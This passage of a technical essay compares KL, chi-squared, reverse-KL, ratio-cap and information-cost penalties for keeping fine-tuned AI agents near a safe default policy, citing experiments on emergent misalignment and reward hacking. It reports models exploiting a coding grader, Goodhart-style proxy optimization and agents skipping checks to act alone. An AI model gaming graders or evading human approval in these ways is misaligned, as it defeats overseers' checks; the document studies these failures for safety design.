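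GPT-3.5-turbo, acting as judge, picked the untrained model's conversations over the 20-nat agent's 89% of the time, and over the 10-nat agent's 85% of the time. Doubling the conversation length halved the divergence per token, but the 10-nat agent still left about the same share of its turns empty, and the 20-nat agent left a larger share empty. Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should watch the total divergence.

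They also argue that the default was an inaccurate model of the people it imitated. Ten nats correspond to a chance of about one in 22,000 under the default. They find it implausible that even one in 22,000 real teachers would repeatedly meet a student's remarks with silence, so the agent was probably further from real teachers than from the default. This is a guess about the training data, which they did not search. The experiment also leaves part of the theory untested, because silence is simple for reasons unrelated to its high reward.

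### An imitator that asks for help

As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose a pessimistic imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any of its plausible hypotheses and asks a person for help with the remaining probability. For example, three hypotheses might assign probabilities of 0%, 1% and 5% to acting alone, and 100%, 99% and 95% to asking for approval. An equal-weight Bayesian imitator would act alone 2% of the time. The pessimistic imitator would never act alone; it would ask for approval 95% of the time and for help with the decision the other 5%.

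If the true description of the people is among the plausible hypotheses, the agent diverges from this imitator at least as much as it diverges from the people themselves. Limiting its divergence from the imitator therefore also limits its divergence from the people, and anything people would never do keeps probability zero. The requests for help become rare over time, but nobody yet knows how to build a practical version for language models, and Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse a simple ensemble of models where a catastrophe is possible.

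Replying to Cohen and colleagues on the forum LessWrong, one reader objected that such a scheme works only until someone wants an AI to do what people can't. Another answered that if we can extrapolate rewards to a new situation, we can probably extrapolate normal behaviour too. It is more plausible that we can extrapolate rewards than normal behaviour because, as a further reply noted, one can recognize a cure for malaria without being able to say which steps towards it would count as normal.

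A reader also compared the silent teacher to adversarial images, which fool a classifier with tiny changes, and suggested that responses should look normal both token by token and in summary. By the data-processing inequality, a cap on the divergence over whole responses already limits how far the distribution of any summary can move from the default's. The cap doesn't help if the default itself assigns too high a probability to the strange summary.

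### Unwanted behaviour in recent experiments

A KL penalty can work well when the reference model is safe. In *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) studied a failure in which training on a narrow set of subtly harmful answers makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on four such datasets, with and without a penalty for diverging from the original, safety-trained model. The table gives the percentage of answers that an automatic judge rated misaligned.

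| Training data | Unrelated questions, no penalty | Unrelated questions, penalty | Same subject, no penalty | Same subject, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 4.0 | 0.4 | 51.6 | 25.7 |
| Legal advice | 25.3 | 2.2 | 22.7 | 8.7 |
| Medical advice | 19.8 | 1.6 | 51.7 | 35.8 |
| Security advice | 26.3 | 2.0 | 16.8 | 6.6 |

The penalty removed at least 90% of the misalignment on unrelated questions, but more than a third of the medical answers were still harmful. Each figure comes from a single training run.

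Kaczér and colleagues set the weight of the penalty rather than the divergence itself, but the bound gives the smallest divergence that fits their results. The original model gave misaligned answers to 0.08% of the unrelated questions, and the unpenalized legal model did so for 25.3%. That change requires at least 1.24 nats per answer, or about 0.006 nats per token in a 200-token answer. The actual divergence was probably larger, since fine-tuning changes style as well, but a monitor that allows 0.01 nats per token couldn't rule out a change this serious.

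The penalty also blocked some harmless learning. On algebra problems with the meanings of the operators swapped, models scored 30% to 38% without the penalty and at most 1% with it. The penalty didn't hurt performance on questions in Faroese, a language the original model could barely handle.

*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) reports a similar conflict in reinforcement learning on coding tasks, where a model can earn reward by exploiting the grader. Without a penalty, the trained model exploited the grader in 49.8% of cases, and in 53.6% when its instructions explicitly forbade it. A heavier KL penalty suppressed the exploit but also held back useful changes, so accuracy stayed within 3 percentage points of the untrained model's. The paper's own method, PPR, suppressed the exploit and kept the gain in accuracy.

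So distance from a safe default is a warning sign. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) also finds that safety and helpfulness scores both fall as fine-tuning moves a model further from its starting point. But the silent teacher shows that being close to the default is weaker evidence of safety than being far from it is of danger, particularly when the default has only learned to predict text.

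### What each reading assumes about the default

On the information-cost reading, the default is whatever the agent can do with little computation. That can be false of a language model. Suppose that in 999 cases out of 1,000 the default reasons for 2,000 tokens before answering, and in the remaining case it answers in 20 tokens. A model that always gives the short answer diverges from this default by 6.9 nats but uses about 1% of the computation, so the penalty would discourage a saving in computation.

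A judge can test whether the default takes the least processing by cutting the number of tokens the agent may use for thinking. If it does, the agent should move towards its default, so an agent whose default is to ask should ask more often. If the agent instead skips its checks and acts alone, asking takes more processing than acting, and the agent will be least careful when its thinking is most limited.

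On the adversary reading, the default marks out where the rewards can be trusted. *From Approximation to Emergence* makes the statistical case that the penalty keeps the policy near the region where the reward model was trained. The robust set of Brekelmans and colleagues lets the adversary subtract more from the scores of actions that the default rarely takes. At β = 1, the limit is 6.9 units for an action the default takes once in 1,000 times, and 0.69 for one it takes half the time.

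That assumption fails if the reward model misscores something the default often does. For example, the default might write insecure code in half of its answers, while the reward model only checks whether the code runs. If the reward model overrates insecure code by one unit, the error is already larger than the adversary could produce at β = 1, and at β = 25 the adversary's limit is only 0.03. The assumption is also doubtful if the reward model learned from another model's responses. To look for such failures, a judge can sample responses from the default, have a slower, more careful grader rescore them, and sort the errors by how common each kind of response is. If the errors are as large for common kinds as for rare ones, staying near the default doesn't protect against them.

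An unsure imitator can fail on both counts. If it assigns a 1% probability to acting alone in a situation it has never seen, that number reflects a lack of data, so it doesn't indicate low effort or provide a trustworthy score. Disagreement among several imitators trained on different samples of the same data would be one sign of this problem. If one gives the harmful event a probability of 1 in 100 and another gives it 1 in a million, the agent's divergence from either is a poor measure of how far it has moved from the people they imitate.

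## Choose the divergence: what changes when KL is replaced

Under a KL penalty, making the default safer only slightly lowers the upper bound on the probability of a harmful event. A designer who wants a safe default to have more effect can replace KL with another divergence and keep the rest of the objective.

### The general solution

An *f-divergence* applies a convex function f, with f(1) = 0, to the ratio π/π0 and averages the result under the default:

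D_f(π‖π0) = Σ π0(a)·f(π(a)/π0(a)).

Put D_f in place of KL, and let κ be the multiplier on the constraint that probabilities sum to 1. Setting the derivative with respect to π(a) to zero gives U(a) − (1/β)·f′(π(a)/π0(a)) = κ, so

π(a) = π0(a)·(f′)⁻¹(β[U(a) − κ]).

If this gives a negative number, the action gets probability zero. The value of κ is whatever makes the probabilities sum to 1.

For KL, f(z) = z·log z − z + 1. Its derivative is log z, whose inverse is the exponential, which gives the softmax rule with κ = (1/β)·log Z. For the *chi-squared divergence*, f(z) = ½(z − 1)². Its derivative is z − 1, so the ratio π/π0 is 1 + β(U − κ), which is linear in utility. At β = 1, a proxy reward 20 units above κ multiplies an action's default probability by about 485 million under KL and by 21 under chi-squared.

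Brekelmans and colleagues work with the family of *α-divergences*. KL is the limit as α approaches 1, and α = 2 gives chi-squared. As α approaches 0, the limit is the reverse KL, KL(π0‖π), which averages under the default policy instead of the new one. With an α-divergence as the penalty, π/π0 equals [1 + (α − 1)·β(U − κ)] raised to the power 1/(α − 1), with negative brackets set to zero. When α is above 1, an action that scores far enough below κ therefore gets probability zero, even if the default often takes it.

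The table shows how often the agent that asks 99% of the time by default acts alone, for a gain of 1 unit:

| β | Reverse KL | KL | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 2.7% | 2.0% |
| 4.6 | 79% | 50% | 5.6% |
| 10 | 90% | 99.6% | 10.9% |
| 25 | 96% | nearly 100% | 26% |
| 100 | 99% | nearly 100% | 100% |

Chi-squared slows the move towards the rare action, but at β = 100 the agent stops asking altogether. Reverse KL puts only a small penalty on making a rare action more likely but a large one on giving up a common action, so at β = 25 the agent still asks in 4% of cases, compared with one in 700 million under KL. Multiplying the stakes by c has the same effect as multiplying β by c, so the table also shows how each agent would respond to the stakes test.

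### Caps on the probability ratio

A designer can also forbid any action from becoming more than C times as likely as under the default. This corresponds to an f that is zero up to C and infinite beyond it. The agent multiplies the probability of its highest-scoring actions by C until the total reaches 1, and drops the rest. If no single action has much default probability, the agent in effect samples from the top 1/C of its default's behaviour. Such an agent is called a *quantilizer* (Taylor, 2016). *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) lists quantilizers among the alternatives to its own method. With C = 10, the agent in the example acts alone 10% of the time, whatever the stakes.

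Capping the ratio of new to default probability at C gives the simplest guarantee. An event with probability p under the default has probability at most C·p under the new policy. For a chi-squared divergence of D, the ceiling is p + √(2D·p(1 − p)). The table compares these ceilings with the KL ceiling from the previous section. Its last column uses a cap of e, about 2.7, which also keeps KL to at most 1 nat.

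| Probability under the default | KL of 1 nat | Chi-squared of 1 | Ratio of at most e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 36% | 15% | 2.7% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 22% | 4.6% | 0.27% |
| 1 in a million | 9.5% | 0.14% | 2.7 in a million |
| 1 in a billion | 5.9% | 0.0045% | 2.7 in a billion |

Making the default a thousand times safer now divides the ceiling by roughly 30 under chi-squared and by 1,000 under a cap. Testing also becomes feasible. To bound an event's probability below 10% with a KL divergence of 1 nat, a judge needed about 1.7 million samples from the default without seeing the event. With a chi-squared divergence of 1, about 660 are enough.

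However, chi-squared is harder to measure than KL, because a few rare responses can account for most of it. Suppose a trained model gives one response 0.1% of the time, and the default gives it once in a million. That response adds 0.5 to the chi-squared divergence but only about 0.006 nats to KL. A judge who draws 500 samples from the trained model has a 61% chance of never seeing it.

### When reward errors have heavy tails

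The exponential in the softmax rule matters most when a proxy reward occasionally goes very wrong. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the proxy as the true utility V plus an error X. They call a distribution *heavy-tailed* if, as x grows, the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than every exponential e^(−tx) with t > 0. They prove that if the proxy is heavy-tailed under the default policy, some policies have arbitrarily high proxy reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence from the default.

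The proof constructs such policies:

1. Pick a high threshold t for the proxy reward.
2. Raise the probability of exceeding t to c/t, for some constant c, and keep the default's proportions above and below the threshold.
3. The average proxy reward rises by at least about c, because responses that score above t now occur with probability c/t.
4. The KL divergence is about (c/t)·log(1/p), where p is the default's chance of exceeding t. With a heavy tail, log(1/p) grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks to zero as t rises.

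For example, suppose the default's chance of a proxy reward above t is 1/t³, and let c be 10. The average proxy reward then rises by about 15 units at each threshold:

| Threshold t | Chance of exceeding it, default | Chance, new policy | KL (nats) | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a million | 10% | 1.06 | 5,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1% | 0.15 | 50,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 10^18 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0003 | 50 million |

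If the default's chance were e^(−t), the same change would take about 10 nats at every threshold. With the heavy tail, the KL-penalized objective has no maximum at any β, because the constant Z in the softmax rule is infinite.

The result also holds for language models, where each step adds a token and the reward depends only on the finished text. Kwa and colleagues show that if true utility V is light-tailed, these policies do no better on it than the default in the limit of zero divergence. "Catastrophic" therefore means that optimization achieves nothing, not necessarily that it does harm. But if the default has a heavy tail of real losses, the same construction applied to −V implies that a policy with almost no KL divergence can be arbitrarily harmful.

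The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think it is more likely that reward and divergence will both grow without limit, in which case true utility might grow too. They are more worried about training that holds KL at a fixed target. An agent can then make its exploits more extreme, which raises the average proxy reward without raising KL, while letting the quality of its other responses fall.

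Their positive result requires light-tailed error that is independent of true utility, V. If V is also light-tailed and has no upper limit, weakening the penalty makes expected true utility grow without limit. Independence is a strong assumption, and one of their counterexamples drops it. There, V follows a standard normal distribution, and the error averages zero at every level of V. The error has a standard deviation of 2 when V is between −1 and 1, and is always zero otherwise. The highest scores then come from mediocre responses with large positive errors, so selecting for ever higher scores leaves expected true utility at zero. Kwa and colleagues suspect that such dependence explains why Gao and colleagues saw overoptimization even though reward models appear to be light-tailed.

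Kwa and colleagues tested the tails of two open reward models. On 16,000 responses written by Llama 7B-chat, the scores from the Starling 7B reward model roughly followed a bell curve. The results for 30,000 strings of random tokens were less clear. They also searched for token sequences that Starling scores too highly. A policy that used the best one 1% of the time would diverge from the default by 13.35 nats and gain less than 0.03 units of reward. The search covered only a tiny part of the possible sequences, and these are small models from 2023, so the results are weak evidence about a reward based on profits or task outcomes. They note that financial returns are heavy-tailed, and that clipping them would make a trading agent indifferent to huge gains and losses.

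A chi-squared penalty prevents this failure if the proxy reward has finite variance under the default, because a policy at divergence D from the default can then raise the average proxy reward by at most √(2D) standard deviations. The penalty fails if the chance that the proxy reward exceeds t is 1/t^1.5, since the variance is then infinite. A cap on π/π0 still works in that case because it only requires the average proxy reward under the default to be finite. But neither method guarantees that high-scoring responses are good. Kwa and colleagues also study an agent that picks at random among responses above a proxy threshold, as a quantilizer does. The cap limits the harm such an agent can do, but if the proxy's error is independent of the true utility V and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the expected true utility falls back to the default's level as the threshold rises.

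### Fine-tuning with a chi-squared penalty

*Direct preference optimization* (DPO) trains a language model on human comparisons without a separate reward model. It inverts the softmax rule to treat (1/β)·log(π/π0) as the reward, then adjusts the policy until these implied rewards match which responses people preferred. Wang and co-authors extended the method to other f-divergences in 2023 by replacing the logarithm with f′. Their version requires a divergence under which the best policy never reduces an action's probability to zero, which rules out chi-squared used on its own.

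Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, avoid this by adding chi-squared divergence to KL. Their method, χPO, replaces log(π/π0) in DPO with π/π0 + log(π/π0). If true rewards range from 0 to R, the optimal policy can make a response at most 1 + βR times as likely as it is under the default, up to a constant factor. With KL alone, the limit is about exp(βR).

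The reason to replace KL with chi-squared divergence is that it limits how much reward errors can grow when the policy changes. If a reward model has an average squared error of ε² on the default's responses, then by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality its average error under a new policy is at most √((1 + 2D)·ε²), where D is the new policy's chi-squared divergence from the default. KL gives no similar bound, since a policy can have a small KL and still put much of its probability on the few responses that the reward model misjudges.

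They illustrate this with four responses. The first is worth 0.5 and has a default probability of 1/2. The second and third are worth 1 and 0, and each has a default probability of only 1/(2n), where n is the number of comparisons. The fourth is worth 0. Because the second and third are so rare, the data may contain neither, and the reward model may then swap their values. In a calculation of this case with n = 1,000 and a penalty coefficient of 0.05, the KL agent gives the worthless rare response 96% of the time. With the mixed penalty, the agent gives it 0.5% of the time and gives the first response over 99% of the time. Even with the best coefficient for the KL agent, about 0.14, it gives the first response only 94% of the time.

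Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a language model with 1 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. GPT-4o compared its summaries with a baseline. The table gives the percentage of comparisons the fine-tuned model won, averaged over three runs.

| Penalty coefficient | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 | 55.8 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 | 50.3 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 | 38.0 |
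| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 | 14.7 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 | 3.4 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 | 0.5 |

At their best settings, the two methods perform equally well to within the margin of error, but a poor setting does much less damage with χPO. Part of that gain comes from a stronger penalty, since χPO adds a second term at the same coefficient and also stays closer to the default in KL. Comparing the two methods at equal KL would be fairer. χPO also got worse after four passes at the larger coefficient.

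The theoretical guarantee assumes that people's choices follow a logit model of a single underlying reward, and the bound grows exponentially with the range of that reward. Huang and colleagues prove that no method can give the same kind of guarantee for preferences in general, which may be cyclic (A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A). They also don't know how to find the ideal coefficient from data.

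Chi-squared also lacks KL's chain rule, so the choice between penalizing tokens and penalizing whole answers matters even more. If each of 1,000 tokens independently has a chi-squared divergence of 0.005, the total KL is about 5 nats, but the chi-squared divergence over whole answers is about 10,000.

### Penalizing the states an agent visits

Laidlaw and colleagues apply the penalty to the *occupancy measure*, which records how often an agent visits each state and takes each action there. Suppose a delivery robot decides at the first of 1,000 steps whether to take a shortcut, and its default policy takes the shortcut on 1% of trips. If the robot always takes it, its action choices differ from the default's at only one step, so the KL divergence between them averages 0.0046 nats per step. But the robot spends nearly the whole trip in places the default rarely visits, so the KL divergence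 between the two occupancy measures is about 4.6 nats.

"Correlated Proxies: A New Definition and Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking" assumes that the proxy has correlation r with the true reward over the states and actions that the default visits. For example, average speed is a reasonable proxy for short commutes when people drive normally, but an agent that optimizes it may find ways to raise the average speed while making commutes longer. The paper defines *reward hacking* as optimizing the proxy in a way that earns less true reward than the default. From the correlation, it derives a penalty proportional to the square root of the chi-squared divergence between the agent's occupancy measure and the default's.

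Laidlaw and colleagues tested KL and chi-squared penalties on actions and on occupancy in simulations of traffic control, pandemic policy and blood-glucose control, and in language-model fine-tuning. Occupancy penalties gave more true reward than action penalties in all four settings. In some, they had difficulty setting an action penalty that prevented reward hacking but still allowed real improvement. Chi-squared was less sensitive to its coefficient than KL and often earned more true reward. Penalizing occupancy requires an extra neural network to estimate the divergence, which adds another source of error.

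Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, start from the same correlation but solve for the worst case directly. Measure the proxy R and the true reward in standard deviations from their averages under the default. The agent's guaranteed improvement in true reward is then

r·E_π[R] − √(1 − r²)·√(χ² − E_π[R]²),

where χ² is twice the chi-squared divergence defined above. The true reward consists of a part that follows the proxy, with weight r, and an unrelated part with weight √(1 − r²). The adversary sets the unrelated part to be lowest wherever the agent has moved for reasons that the proxy's values don't account for, and the second square root measures how far it has moved in that way.

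When the correlation is 0.9, an agent that always picks a response the default gives 10% of the time, with a proxy score of 2, has a guaranteed improvement of 0.83. If it always picks a response the default gives 0.1% of the time, with a score of 3, the guarantee falls to −11. The correlation would have to exceed 0.995 for the second guarantee to be positive. In states that the default never visits, the adversary can make the reward arbitrarily bad.

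In five environments, the new method had better worst-case returns than the one from Laidlaw and colleagues, as expected, since it optimizes the worst case. More usefully, Liu and colleagues report higher average rewards and less variation over a wide range of correlations. A variant for rewards built from known features shows which features the adversary would exploit, so a designer can see where the proxy most needs checking.

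Both penalties grow in proportion to the reward, so multiplying all rewards by ten does not change the agent's behaviour. As with Maenhout's investor, steady behaviour in a stakes test does not show whether the designer chose the right r.

### Information costs other than mutual information

On the information-cost reading, we should choose the divergence based on evidence about how people and machines learn. Dean and Neligh's experiments are evidence against mutual information, the standard *Shannon cost*. People responded to higher rewards more weakly than it predicts, and they found similar states harder to tell apart than dissimilar ones, which it does not predict.

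*Modeling information acquisition* (Bloedel, Denti and Pomatto, 2026) provides a framework that covers many alternatives. As shown earlier, mutual information is the smallest average KL divergence between the agent's behaviour in each state and a single distribution. The paper replaces KL with a general divergence and again lets the agent choose the distribution that minimizes the total. In the simplest case, called *Csiszár information*, the optimal policy follows the general formula from the start of this section, with the agent's chosen distribution in place of π0. Fosgerau and colleagues had generalized the logit result similarly, but Bloedel and colleagues point out that one can't always interpret the costs in that earlier work as costs of acquiring information.

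The choice of f then determines how accuracy responds to rewards. In Dean and Neligh's experiment, average accuracy rose from 67% to 75% as the reward grew nineteenfold. When fitted to accuracy at the lowest reward, KL and chi-squared both predict almost perfect accuracy at the highest, and reverse KL predicts 97%. Within the α family, matching both averages requires an α of about −10, which makes the cost so steep that it almost caps accuracy. The averages combine people with different abilities, so they don't identify any individual's cost function, but they show how far the Shannon cost's predictions are from the data.

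Other alternatives change different aspects of behaviour:

- *Posterior-separable costs* keep the idea that learning costs depend on the agent's updated beliefs, but allow any convex measure of certainty instead of entropy. If that measure stays the same for every prior, the trap rate among tasks that the agent handles alone still doesn't change when traps become more common.
- *Neighbourhood-based costs*, from Hébert and Woodford, make nearby states harder to distinguish. Accuracy then rises smoothly with the distance between states, whereas the Shannon cost predicts a sudden jump wherever the best action changes.
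- *Log-likelihood-ratio costs*, from Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz, add up KL divergences between what the agent would observe in each pair of states, with a separate weight for each pair. Running the same independent test twice costs exactly twice as much.

Bloedel and colleagues add a posterior-separable cost called *nested Shannon entropy*, which sorts states into groups. The agent first learns which group it is in and then which state within the group. Returning to the trap example, suppose half of the traps are obvious and half are subtle. Recognizing an obvious trap has a price of 0.5 per nat, and telling a subtle one from a safe task has a price of 2. Solving the model gives these probabilities of acting alone:

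| Task | Shannon cost (λ = 1) | Nested cost |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 98.6% | 96.9% |
| Obvious trap | 15.2% | 3.2% |
| Subtle trap | 15.2% | 61% |

The Shannon cost also depends on the agent's prior beliefs. A check that is right 90% of the time provides 0.37 nats when half of the tasks contain traps, but only 0.017 nats when 1% do. A program that scans a task's files needs the same computing time in both cases. An *experimental cost*, such as a log-likelihood-ratio cost, depends on the check and not on the agent's beliefs. The difference can change whether the agent runs the check. If 90% of tasks contain traps, this check gains 0.18 units on average over always asking. At 1 unit per nat, the Shannon cost is 0.15, so the agent runs the check. If the check has a fixed cost of 0.37, the agent always asks instead. For an AI agent whose checks use a known amount of computation, an experimental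 cost seems the better model.

### A guide to choosing

By the duality argument that Brekelmans and colleagues apply to KL, any convex penalty can be read as an adversary who changes rewards. The divergence determines how large those changes can be. At β = 1, the adversary's best reply under a KL penalty subtracts at most 4.6 units from the reward of an action with a default probability of 1%, and at most 13.8 units if the default probability is one in a million. Under chi-squared, the limits are 99 and 999,999 units. Under both penalties, the adversary must raise other rewards to compensate.

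The information-cost reading leaves less room to replace KL. Gottwald and Braun found that only KL gives the same total cost however the agent divides a decision into stages. A designer who uses chi-squared therefore has a good argument based on reward errors but a weak one based on information-processing cost.

| What the designer believes | Suitable penalty | Information-cost reading | Adversary reading |
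|---|---|---|---|
| Each nat has a fixed cost, or reward errors are light-tailed and unrelated to quality | KL | Yes | Yes |
| The reward model's average squared error on the default's responses is known | Chi-squared, on visited states if actions have lasting effects | Weak | Yes |
| The proxy's correlation with the true reward is known | Liu and colleagues' worst case | No, since the penalty depends on the proxy | Yes |
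| Rewards may be badly wrong, but the default is safe | Cap on π/π0 | Only as a limit on choice | Yes |
| The default's common habits matter more than its rare ones | Reverse KL | Weak | Yes |
| Checks use a known amount of computation | Experimental cost | Yes | Not as a guard against reward errors |
| Some dangers are harder to recognize than others | Neighbourhood-based or nested cost | Yes | Not as a guard against reward errors |

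For an agent with a well-tested default and a learned reward, I would start with a cap or a chi-squared penalty, because both let us use tests of the default to judge how the agent will behave. Neither helps much if the default is poorly understood.

None of these penalties on the policy represents distrust of the odds. A designer concerned about both learning costs and wrong beliefs can keep two terms with separate coefficients, as Hansen and colleagues do. They suggest checking whether each coefficient is plausible by converting it into the limit it implies. For the bet on the unknown urn, θ = 1 means that the agent evaluates the bet as if its chance of winning were 27% instead of 50%, a change of 0.11 nats. The designer can then judge whether the agent's evidence about the urn is poor enough to justify that change.
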